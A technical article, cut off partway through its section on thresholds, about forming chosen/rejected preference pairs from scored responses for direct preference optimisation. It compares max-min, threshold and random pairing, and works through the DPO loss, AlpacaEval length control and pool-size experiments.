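# Building preference pairs from reward scores for direct preference optimisation: highest-versus-lowest, threshold and random pairing

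## From scored responses to preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model directly on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

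In the original outline, people compare two sampled responses per prompt, and each comparison produces one preference pair. Many developers have since replaced these people with a scorer, which is anything that gives each response a number, such as a trained reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a programmatic check like a test suite for code. This saves labour, but the developer must then choose which pairs to build from the scored responses. Eight responses to one prompt, for example, can form 28 different pairs.

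### The pipeline

A developer first samples n responses to each prompt, usually from the model to be trained. The scorer rates every response in this candidate pool, and a pairing rule then selects pairs from it. In each pair, the higher-scoring response is the chosen response and the lower-scoring one is the rejected response. The difference between their scores is the score gap, which many papers call the reward margin. Finally, the developer runs DPO training on the resulting dataset.

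*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional rule, which pairs the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one, usually with n = 5 responses. In the paper's experiments with this rule, performance did not improve steadily, and often fell, as the pool grew towards 200 responses.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese and English models whose preference data combined highest-versus-lowest pairing with score thresholds. The team sampled four responses per prompt, and a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored each for helpfulness with an integer from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response was chosen and the lowest-scoring response rejected. When scores tied, the team randomly drew one response from those tied at the top and up to two from those tied at the bottom. It kept a prompt only if the best response scored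 above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. For safety prompts, which had their own five-point scale, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The team also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO rests on a standard model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has some underlying reward r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

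$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

Human preferences do not always fit a single ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that annotators differ from one another and that preferences can form cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different attributes decide different comparisons. Pairs built from scores can never form a cycle, because scores are ordered. This makes the data consistent but not necessarily correct. When people's preferences do form a cycle, at least one of the scorer's labels must contradict them.

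To get from this model to a training loss, Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The best possible model under that goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

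$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. When one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula, it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(z_\theta)\big], \qquad z_\theta = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big], \qquad h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

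Here D is the dataset of pairs, E is an average over it, x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to the whole response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the frozen reference model. The log-probability ratio h_θ(x, y) is the logarithm of π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The constant β controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference. DPO trains the implicit margin z_θ, which measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference.

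With a smaller β, the model must move further to reach the same implicit margin. With β = 0.5, the value in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, a margin of 2 requires the two log-probability ratios to differ by 4. With β = 0.1, another common setting, they must differ by 20.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, in which DPO picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, assuming they came from a Bradley-Terry model. That assumption is false for labels from a scorer.

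### What the loss leaves out

The scores determine only which response is y_w and which is y_l. They do not appear in the loss, so it treats a pair with a score gap of 0.1 the same way as a pair with a gap of 7.

If the scores were true Bradley-Terry rewards and the labels were random draws, as the model assumes, the better response would win 52.5% of draws in a pair with a gap of 0.1 and 99.9% in a pair with a gap of 7. Repeated draws would preserve the size of the gap, because the first pair would come out reversed almost half the time and the loss would pull its implicit margin towards 0.1. When a scorer assigns the labels, the response with the higher score wins every time, so a near-tie is treated as a certainty. For either pair taken alone, the loss then keeps falling as the implicit margin grows without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024)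 reports that DPO drifts this way in practice, with implicit rewards tending towards infinite size. Sometimes the probability of the chosen responses also falls towards zero. The loss permits this because it constrains only the margin, which can grow while the probabilities of both responses shrink.

The gradient tells the same story in more detail. For one pair the loss is −log σ(z), and its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The reference model's terms are constants, so by the chain rule

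$$\nabla_\theta\,[-\log \sigma(z_\theta)] = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−z) weights the pair. The weight is 0.12 when the model already orders the pair as labelled with an implicit margin of 2, and 0.88 when it orders the pair the other way by the same margin. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model orders differently from the label, even when the label is wrong.

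If training starts from the reference model, both probability ratios equal 1 at the first update, so both logarithms equal 0 and every pair has z = 0 and the same weight, one half. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note that a larger gap in the ratings does not change the initial weight in their own runs of an iterative form of DPO, where each round resets the reference to the current model. The gradients can still differ, because the bracket depends on the two texts. Later the weights also spread out, according to how easily the model separates one text from the other. The score gap may well correlate with that ease, but it can affect the weights only through that correlation.

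Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) prove in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that, for pairing rules based on ranks, DPO's objective and gradient depend on the scoring rule only through the pairs it produces. Changing the scorer therefore affects training only if it changes the pairs, but that effect can be large. In one of their tasks, a successful output had to be feasible and meet a mass target. They built two sets of 4,000 pairs from the same pool, using the same critic, base model and training recipe. The trained model succeeded on 13.4% of its attempts when responses were ranked by the plain sum of the two component scores, and on 31.1% when feasibility was a hard gate.

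Some variants of DPO put the score gap back into the loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object that DPO treats slight and strong preferences alike, and they require the implicit margin to exceed an offset that grows with the strength of the preference. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the offset as Δ = α f(score gap), where f is an increasing function and α sets the offset's strength. The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(z − Δ) and its weight σ(Δ − z). With α = 1 and f(t) = t, the pairs with gaps of 0.1 and 7 start with weights of 0.52 and 0.999 instead of one half each. A target margin that is the same for every pair, the simplest case of the general loss in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), shifts all the weights alike, regardless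 of the gap. Reward model distillation goes further and trains the implicit margin to match the gap given by an explicit reward model. Methods that use the gap depend more on the scorer's numbers, so they presumably inherit more of its errors.

Under plain DPO, the reward gap can affect training only through which pairs are selected. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) shows this effect in image generation. Four images per prompt give six possible pairs, and the paper compares training with the same loss on all six, on the pair with the largest gap, and on the pair with the smallest. The largest-gap pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final result, the smallest-gap pairs improved the model slowly, and training on all six pairs fell in between.

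Selection also determines how often each comparison appears, which affects what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a model with one adjustable parameter, too few to represent every reward function. With one mix of comparisons, DPO reversed part of the true preference order and lowered the model's average reward to 0.895. With ten copies of each of the three comparisons, the average reward was 1.17. Real language models are far more flexible, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but a rule that repeats some comparisons more than others can still affect the result.

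### Three rules on one pool

Take a pool of eight responses with scores 9.1, 7.8, 7.2, 6.5, 6.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 2.0. There are 28 ways to pair them.

Max-min pairing makes one pair per prompt from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Here those score 9.1 and 2.0, a gap of 7.1, and the other six responses go unused.

The second approach keeps every pair that passes a threshold, which can apply to the score gap or to the scores themselves. A gap threshold keeps every pair whose scores differ by more than a set value. A threshold of 2 keeps 14 of the 28 pairs, with a mean gap of 3.86. The lowest response, which scores 2.0, is the rejected member of seven of them. In one of those seven, the chosen response is the second worst in the pool, because its score of 4.9 is still 2.9 points higher. A score cut takes chosen responses from above a set score and rejected ones from below it. With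 the cut at 7, three responses lie above and five below, which gives 15 pairs with a mean gap of 3.05. Every chosen response then scores at least 7.2, but some gaps are small, such as the 0.7 between 7.2 and 6.5.

Random pairing draws two responses at random and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for instance, uses a uniform draw from a prompt's possible pairs. A random pair from this pool has an expected score gap of 2.5. If the draw instead takes one response from each side of a score cut, the expected gap is 3.05, the mean gap for that cut.

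| Rule | Pairs from this pool | Mean gap | Mean chosen score | Lowest possible chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Gap threshold of 2 | 14 | 3.86 | 7.59 | 4.9 |
| Score cut at 7 | 15 | 3.05 | 8.03 | 7.2 |
| Random, whole pool | as many as drawn, up to 28 | 2.5 (expected) | 7.38 (expected) | 4.9 |

Developers often combine rules. Tsai and colleagues had a judge rate responses from 0 to 6. They accepted any response that scored at least 5 as chosen and paired it with every response rated at least 2 points lower, though they relaxed this margin in one special case. Similarly, requiring a chosen score of at least 7 and a gap of at least 2 in the pool above keeps ten pairs. Their mean gap is 3.92 and the lowest chosen score is 7.2.

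Extra pairs add less expense when a scorer labels them than when people do. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* considers the case where responses are cheap to generate but human comparisons are expensive, which makes it expensive to label every pair in a pool. A scorer can rate eight responses in eight evaluations, and those scores determine the labels for all 28 pairs. Training on the pairs still takes time. A thousand prompts with pools like this one would give 1,000 pairs under max-min pairing and 14,000 under the gap threshold. In a real dataset, the threshold would draw more pairs from prompts with widely spread scores and none from prompts whose responses all score about the same.

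The meaning of a threshold also depends on the scorer's scale. A threshold of two points means something different for a judge model that scores out of ten than for a trained reward model with unbounded output, so a value that works for one scorer cannot simply be copied to another.

### Wrong labels and mediocre chosen responses

Writers on preference data use "label noise" for two largely unrelated faults. The first is a wrong label, where the chosen response is actually the worse of the two. In the pool above, the pair scored 7.8 and 7.2 could plausibly be mislabelled, since a modest error in either score would reverse the order. The risk grows as the gap between the scores shrinks relative to the scorer's error. The second fault is a correct label on a pair whose chosen response is mediocre. The 4.9 response may well be better than the 2.0 response, in which case a perfect scorer would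 give the pair the same label, but training on it favours a response that six others in the pool outscore.

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) uses "noisy" in something like the second sense. The concern is that DPO reinforces low-quality chosen responses and pushes the model away from rejected responses that are actually good. For example, if the 7.8 response in the pool is rejected in a pair with the 9.1 response, the label may be right, but DPO lowers the probability of the second-best response of the eight.

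The two faults call for different remedies. A more accurate scorer reduces wrong labels but does nothing about the 4.9 response. A gap threshold also reduces wrong labels, by removing near-ties, but sets no minimum score for the chosen response. A score cutoff sets that minimum but allows near-ties between responses just above and just below it. Max-min pairing handles both faults fairly well within a single pool, but the best of eight poor responses is still poor, which is presumably why the LLM-jp-4 team required a best score above 6.

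Wrong labels and mediocre chosen responses affect the model differently. A wrong label gives the gradient the wrong sign, so the model becomes more likely to produce the worse response relative to the better one. When the label is right but the chosen response is mediocre, the gradient has the right sign, but the comparison has little to do with producing excellent answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones. If that holds generally, mediocre chosen responses could lead to a disappointing model even when every label is correct.

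### How the experiments measure success

Most experiments on pairing rules report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline and the judge are both GPT-4 Turbo by default.

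Judge models like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how far this distorts the raw figure by asking one and the same GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate was 22.9% in the first case and 64.3% in the second. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta \text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta \text{len})}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

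The first difference compares the general quality of the tested model m with that of the baseline b. The middle term accounts for the difference in length, Δlen, scaled by its standard deviation, and the last accounts for how hard the instruction x is. These θ values are regression coefficients, unrelated to the parameters in the DPO loss. The length-controlled figure is the average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length.

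After the correction, the same GPT-4 model's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions are relatively simple and in English, and that the method does not correct the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for text that resembles its own.

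The second bias complicates research on pairing because the scorer used to build the pairs may share the judge's preferences. In the main runs of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the training responses, generated some of them, and then judged the results. Their Llama model gained 13.6 points of length-controlled win rate. With an open-weight Llama model as annotator, the gain was 8.4 points, and they could not determine how much of the difference came from better ratings and how much from the judge's preference for its own style. They also used a different judge and different baselines from the public leaderboard, so the correlation of 0.98 is not evidence that their figures are reliable. The metric can also be gamed. They cite an experiment in which a specially crafted output, repeated for every instruction, reached 86.5%.

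Differences between pairing rules are often only a few points, so they could also be due to chance. With 805 instructions, a raw win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If two such rates are treated as independent, the difference between them must be about 5 points to exceed two standard errors, although a paired comparison on the same instructions could detect a smaller difference. The standard error that AlpacaEval reports for the length-controlled rate is much smaller, at most 0.26 in these runs, but Tsai and colleagues point out that it describes the fit of the regression, not sampling error. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs, which a study cannot measure if it trains each configuration only once.

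## Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Max-min pairing uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each pool, so 60,000 prompts give at most 60,000 pairs, regardless of pool size. A larger pool mainly changes which two responses are paired.

If several responses tie for the highest or lowest score, the developer can choose among them at random, as in the pipeline of the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. If every response has the same score, the developer can't form a pair and drops the prompt. Exact ties are rare with a trained reward model, which outputs a number with many decimal places, but a judge model that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5 will often give several responses the same score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had their judge score each response three times and averaged the results because the scores varied between attempts.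 Averaging also makes ties rarer, since the average of three such scores can take 16 values instead of 6.

When a programmatic check only passes or fails each response, all the passes tie for the highest score and all the failures tie for the lowest, so max-min pairing amounts to drawing one pass and one failure at random. A prompt yields no pair if all n responses get the same result. If the model passes the prompt with probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fairly easy prompt with p = 0.9, that is 66% with four responses and 19% with 16. With this kind of check, a larger pool therefore adds pairs because fewer prompts drop out.

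Developers often add further conditions. The pipeline in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes reasoning models for Cantonese, samples four responses per prompt, two of them with an instruction to be extremely detailed. A composite score combines the judge's ratings with the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The chosen response must have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and if the top response does not, the next-best eligible response takes its place. The two composite scores must also differ by at least 1.0. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger. The LLM-jp-4 team removed pairs of very unequal length to keep length from influencing training, whereas the Cantonese condition makes the longer answer the preferred one in every pair.

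### Origins and current use

Yuan and colleagues credit the highest-versus-lowest rule to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues. In their procedure, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters generated four responses to each prompt and judged them. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs produced a second model. Repeating the process with that model gave 6,942 pairs, which were used to train a third. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% before DPO to 15.38% for the second model and 20.44% for the third.

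In the same month, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to training reward models in *West-of-N*. They took the best and worst of 64 responses, as ranked by an existing preference model, and added these pairs to the human comparisons used to train a new reward model. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 70.9% to 72.5%. When they paired the best response with a random one instead, accuracy fell to 69.5%, so using the worst response helped in their setting.

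Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used a version of this method that many later studies copied. They sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which gives moderately varied text, and scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same pipeline and cites earlier results in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

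In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran seven rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with prompts from 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Their standard pipeline used a larger pool, sampling 16 responses to each problem. It paired the highest score with the lowest and dropped any problem whose 16 scores were identical. They used this pipeline as the baseline for an adaptive method that stops sampling once another response no longer seems worth the computation. The adaptive method reached comparable accuracy with fewer samples, and needed fewer still in later rounds.

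### How the gap grows with the pool

If the scores in a pool follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest has a known value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score gap}] = d_2(n)\, s$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and d₂(n) is a constant that depends only on the number of responses. The constant comes from quality control, where engineers use the range of small samples to monitor a process. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it for samples of up to 25, and *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives formulas for samples of up to 1,000. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the highest and lowest scores each lie, on average, half the gap from the mean.

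| Responses in the pool | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Average distance of each extreme from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 2.75 |
| 400 | 5.94 | 2.97 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of responses sampled, so the first few responses widen it most. Going from two responses to five adds 1.2 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 200 adds just under 2 and requires more than twelve times as many responses.

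Real scores are only approximately normal. Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 10 and its scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives a gap of 3.5 points with five responses and 8.2 with 200. The second gap is nearly the whole scale, so the normal approximation would have failed by then. Reward model scores have no such limits, but Wan and colleagues note that they are sometimes skewed, with a few extremely low outliers. In that case, the lowest score moves away from the mean faster than the highest as the number of responses grows.

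### More samples without better models

A larger pool of responses gives a better chosen response and a wider gap between the highest and lowest scores. Both should help, so a developer who can afford it might sample hundreds of responses per prompt. Xiao and colleagues tested whether larger pools help with four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in an instruction-tuned version and a base version that they first fine-tuned on conversations. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions, and scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM. They trained each model for a single pass over the pairs.

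The instruction-tuned Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.23% with five responses per prompt, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The training loss fell over the same range, so the model became better at separating chosen from rejected responses even as the judge rated its own answers slightly worse.

A drop of 3.2 points between 5 and 400 responses could be chance, given the sampling error of a benchmark with 805 instructions. The raw win rate fell further, from 47.86% to 42.04%, so the length correction does not explain the decline. The other three models, which Xiao and colleagues tested with up to 200 responses, showed no steady gain either. The base Llama model fluctuated, the base Mistral model tended downwards, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved a little before declining. It is safer to conclude that the extra samples brought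 no benefit than that they did harm. Even that is surprising, because the chosen responses did improve. The average score of the top three responses kept rising with the size of the pool, under both ArmoRM and a second reward model, Skywork.

### Twenty-one pairings

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a better pair within the same pool. For each prompt they sampled 200 responses, computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on every dataset, which made 84 training runs.

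In most cases, the best pairing was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected one two standard deviations below it. This gave the instruction-tuned Llama model a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than max-min pairing with five responses. Pairs with close scores did badly. The same model reached only 34.63% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above. No pairing lowered any model's win rate below its starting point, which was 23.75% for this model.

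They repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 responses per prompt. The length-controlled win rates, in percent, were:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
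| 1 standard deviation above | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.42 | (same position) |

The choice of rejected response matters a great deal here. Replacing the lowest response with one that lies two standard deviations below the mean adds 7 points in the first column and 11 in the second. Moving the rejected response closer to the mean, to one standard deviation below it or to the mean itself, changes the first column little. The scores of 49.09, 48.27 and 48.21 are too close to rank the three positions, though scores in the second column are higher for the lower positions. The choice of chosen response makes little difference as long as the rejected one lies at one of these three positions.

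The jump is surprisingly large for such a small change to the data. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of responses fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is nine out of 400. The better rejected response was therefore roughly the ninth worst in its pool, while max-min pairing used the worst. Their scores differ by about one standard deviation, out of a total range of nearly six. Choosing the response eight places up from the bottom recovers everything that max-min pairing lost as the pool grew, and adds a few points more.

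Xiao and colleagues also tried positions three and four standard deviations from the mean, using pools of 200. With the highest response as chosen, the win rate was 43.11% against the lowest response, 43.61% against the response nearest to four standard deviations below the mean, and 44.10% against the one nearest to three. These three rules must often have picked the same response, because the lowest of 200 normal scores lies on average only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. Xiao and colleagues conclude that positions beyond two standard deviations add nothing, but the three runs are closer to a repetition of one experiment. They suggest that runs on nearly identical data differ by about a point. The 48.12% obtained at two standard deviations below the mean exceeds all three results by much more than that.

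### The best of n against the worst of five

Their remedy is to choose the two responses from pools of different sizes. The developer samples n responses and uses the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five drawn at random from the same n. With n = 5, this is ordinary max-min pairing. As n grows, the chosen response's average score rises while the rejected response's average score stays the same.

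With this rule, performance rose as n went from 5 to 200 for all four models, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200. In some cases the gains shrank at larger n, as expected, because the maximum score grows slowly. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama model with Skywork as the scorer, and performance again improved with n before levelling off. They did not include ordinary max-min pairing in this repeat, so it remains unclear whether the decline seen with that method is specific to ArmoRM. Training with the new rule did not lower the models' scores on four academic benchmarks. In grade-school mathematics, for example, the score was 77.26% with n = 200, compared with 75.06% before DPO.

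They describe the worst of five as a proxy for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but it is a poor one. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two below in only about 11% of pools. A developer would have to take the lowest of about 27 to reach two on average. The rule still works, because a rejected response one standard deviation below the mean did almost as well in the 400-sample experiment. Taking the worst of five also reliably avoids the extreme bottom of a large pool.

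It is less clear whether the remedy justifies the extra sampling. Generating 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt produces almost 13 million responses, compared with 320,000 for five. Xiao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% with 400 responses per prompt, which matches their 400-sample result for the position two standard deviations below the mean. They compare this with the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues had reported for DPO on the same model with max-min pairing and five responses. The difference is 0.9 points for 80 times as many samples, although the raw win rate improved by 2.7 points. However, when Xiao and colleagues tested five-sample max-min pairing themselves, it scored 45.23%, about 3 points lower than Meng and colleagues had reported. That gap is as large as the improvement from the best of the 21 pairings.

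The scorer seems to matter more than any of this. When Meng and colleagues built their pairs with PairRM, DPO brought the same Llama model to 40.3%. The model reached the 48.2% after they replaced PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM and kept the pairing rule and the number of responses the same.

### Why the lowest response works badly

Xiao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. For large n, extreme value theory places the expected highest and lowest scores about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the mean, so that the gap is roughly

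$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) \approx 2s\sqrt{2\log n}$$

They put the gap between the highest and lowest rewards into the DPO loss term log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which flattens out as the gap grows. They conclude that a large pool of responses weakens the learning signal and leads the model to overfit to outliers.

The approximation is loose, giving 6.5 standard deviations at n = 200 where the correct value is 5.5, but the larger problem is that r stands for two different things. In the DPO loss, r is the implicit reward, which comes from the probabilities of the model being trained. In the formula for the gap, r is the scorer's output, which affects DPO only through the choice of pairs, as Cieślak and Łubiński proved. Multiplying every ArmoRM score by 100 would leave the max-min pairs and the trained model unchanged, yet the saturation formula would predict a much weaker signal.

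The 400-sample results also fit the argument badly. Pairing the highest-scoring response with a response two standard deviations below the mean reached 49.09%, while pairing the lowest-scoring response with one at two standard deviations above the mean reached 39.35%. If the scores are symmetric, both pairings have an expected gap of 4.97 standard deviations. A long lower tail would make the second gap somewhat larger, but a difference of almost 10 points is hard to attribute to the size of the gap.

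Ordinary overfitting is also doubtful. The concern arose because the max-min dataset had the lowest training loss of the six for which Xiao and colleagues recorded it. However, training made only one pass over the data, so the loss at each step came from pairs that the model had not yet trained on. The low loss therefore means that the model had learned to tell the best responses in a large pool from the worst, even in new pairs, but this did little to improve its answers.

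This points to a simpler possibility, that the lowest of several hundred responses is often degenerate. It may repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit, switch language halfway, or stop after a few words. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a model's responses are like this and that the scorer always ranks them last. The rejected response would then be degenerate in 5% of pairs with five responses per prompt, 18% with 20, 45% with 60 and 98% with 400. The ninth-worst response of 400 would usually be an ordinary bad answer, because only about four of the 400 would be degenerate. These proportions fit fairly well with the observed pattern of a small gain up to 20 responses, a decline by 60, and a recovery when the rejected response is taken from slightly higher in the ranking. Degenerate responses would also be expected to produce low outliers in the scores, like those Wan and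 colleagues describe. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would be an easy way to check.

Degenerate text is easy to tell from a good answer, so the implicit margin grows quickly and the pair soon loses most of its weight in the gradient. This part of the saturation argument holds if it refers to the model's margin and not to the scorer's gap. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the loss reaches its lowest values when the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, regardless of the probability of the chosen one. A model can therefore reach a low loss by making gibberish even less likely, and since it rarely produced gibberish in the first place, its normal answers need not change.

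Some developers deliberately train models to avoid degenerate outputs. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes small models that read text from document images, and its pipeline keeps degenerate outputs as rejected responses for this purpose. That is sensible when the model does degenerate in use. But if a chat model degenerates only once in a hundred responses, using nearly every pair in the dataset to discourage degeneration is a poor use of the data.

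A response that attempts the task can evidently be a good one to reject even if it is unlikely under the reference model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) tested this on programming problems, choosing each rejected response from eight candidates. The selection favoured unlikely candidates in one dataset and likely ones in another, and ignored likelihood in a third. The comparison used only the 20,136 prompts for which all three selected responses ran to completion, passed the same share of unit tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. For all five sources of rejected responses, favouring unlikely candidates gave better results than ignoring likelihood. Pace and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a gain by dropping the least likely of their max-min pairs, but they were training a reward model and did not hold quality fixed. If the minima in the Xiao study are a problem, the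 cause is probably their content, and their low probability is at most a symptom.

The other serious candidate explanation is scorer error at the extremes. Taking the lowest of 400 scores selects for bad responses but also for responses that the scorer has badly underrated, and DPO would then push the model away from good answers. The evidence is mixed. Pace and colleagues prove that if a preference model's probabilities are within ε of the truth for every possible pair, the label on a max-min pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the pool grows without limit. That condition includes the strangest pairs, where a scorer is least reliable. They warned that choosing from a large pool could exploit such weaknesses, but they saw no sign of it with up to 64 responses, and the labels became more accurate as the pool grew, as judged by GPT-4. In the Xiao study, which used a different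 scorer and task, the win rate had already fallen at 60 responses.

The same study also suggests that any such errors are concentrated among the lowest-scoring responses. If the scorer overrated some responses, the highest-scoring of 400 should be a worse choice than one two standard deviations above the mean, but the 400-sample results show no consistent difference between the two.

A larger pool has another drawback besides degenerate text and scorer errors. Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find that it widens the margins between responses but leaves the comparisons less well connected to one another. This may be part of the problem, but it doesn't easily explain why moving the rejected response up eight places out of 400 makes such a difference.

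Finally, some of the decline may come from the training settings. Xiao and colleagues list one learning rate and one β for each model, and β was 0.01 for the instruction-tuned Llama model. With β that small, a model trained to a very low loss has moved far from its reference. Meng and colleagues found that tuning such settings is crucial for DPO and related methods. Settings that suit pairs from a pool of five may well be too aggressive for pairs from a pool of 400, and a higher β or an earlier stop might reverse part of the decline without changing the pairing rule.

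## Keeping every pair that passes a threshold

Max-min pairing uses only one of the 120 possible pairs in a pool of 16 responses. A developer who wants more data from the same pool can keep every pair that passes a threshold.

### Gap thresholds and score cuts

A gap threshold, δ, applies only to differences between scores, so adding three points to every score in the pool would leave the pairs unchanged. A prompt whose responses range from terrible to poor can therefore supply as many pairs as one whose responses range from good to excellent, even though its chosen responses will be poor.

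With a score cut, the number of pairs depends on how high the scores are. If m of the n responses score above the cut, pairing each of them with every response below it gives m(n − m) pairs. The responses to a very hard prompt may all fall below the cut, and those to a very easy prompt may all fall above it. In either case the prompt yields no pairs. If each response independently has probability q of scoring above the cut, the expected number of pairs is n(n − 1)q(1 − q). With eight responses, that is 14 pairs when q is 0.5 and about 5 when q is 0.1.

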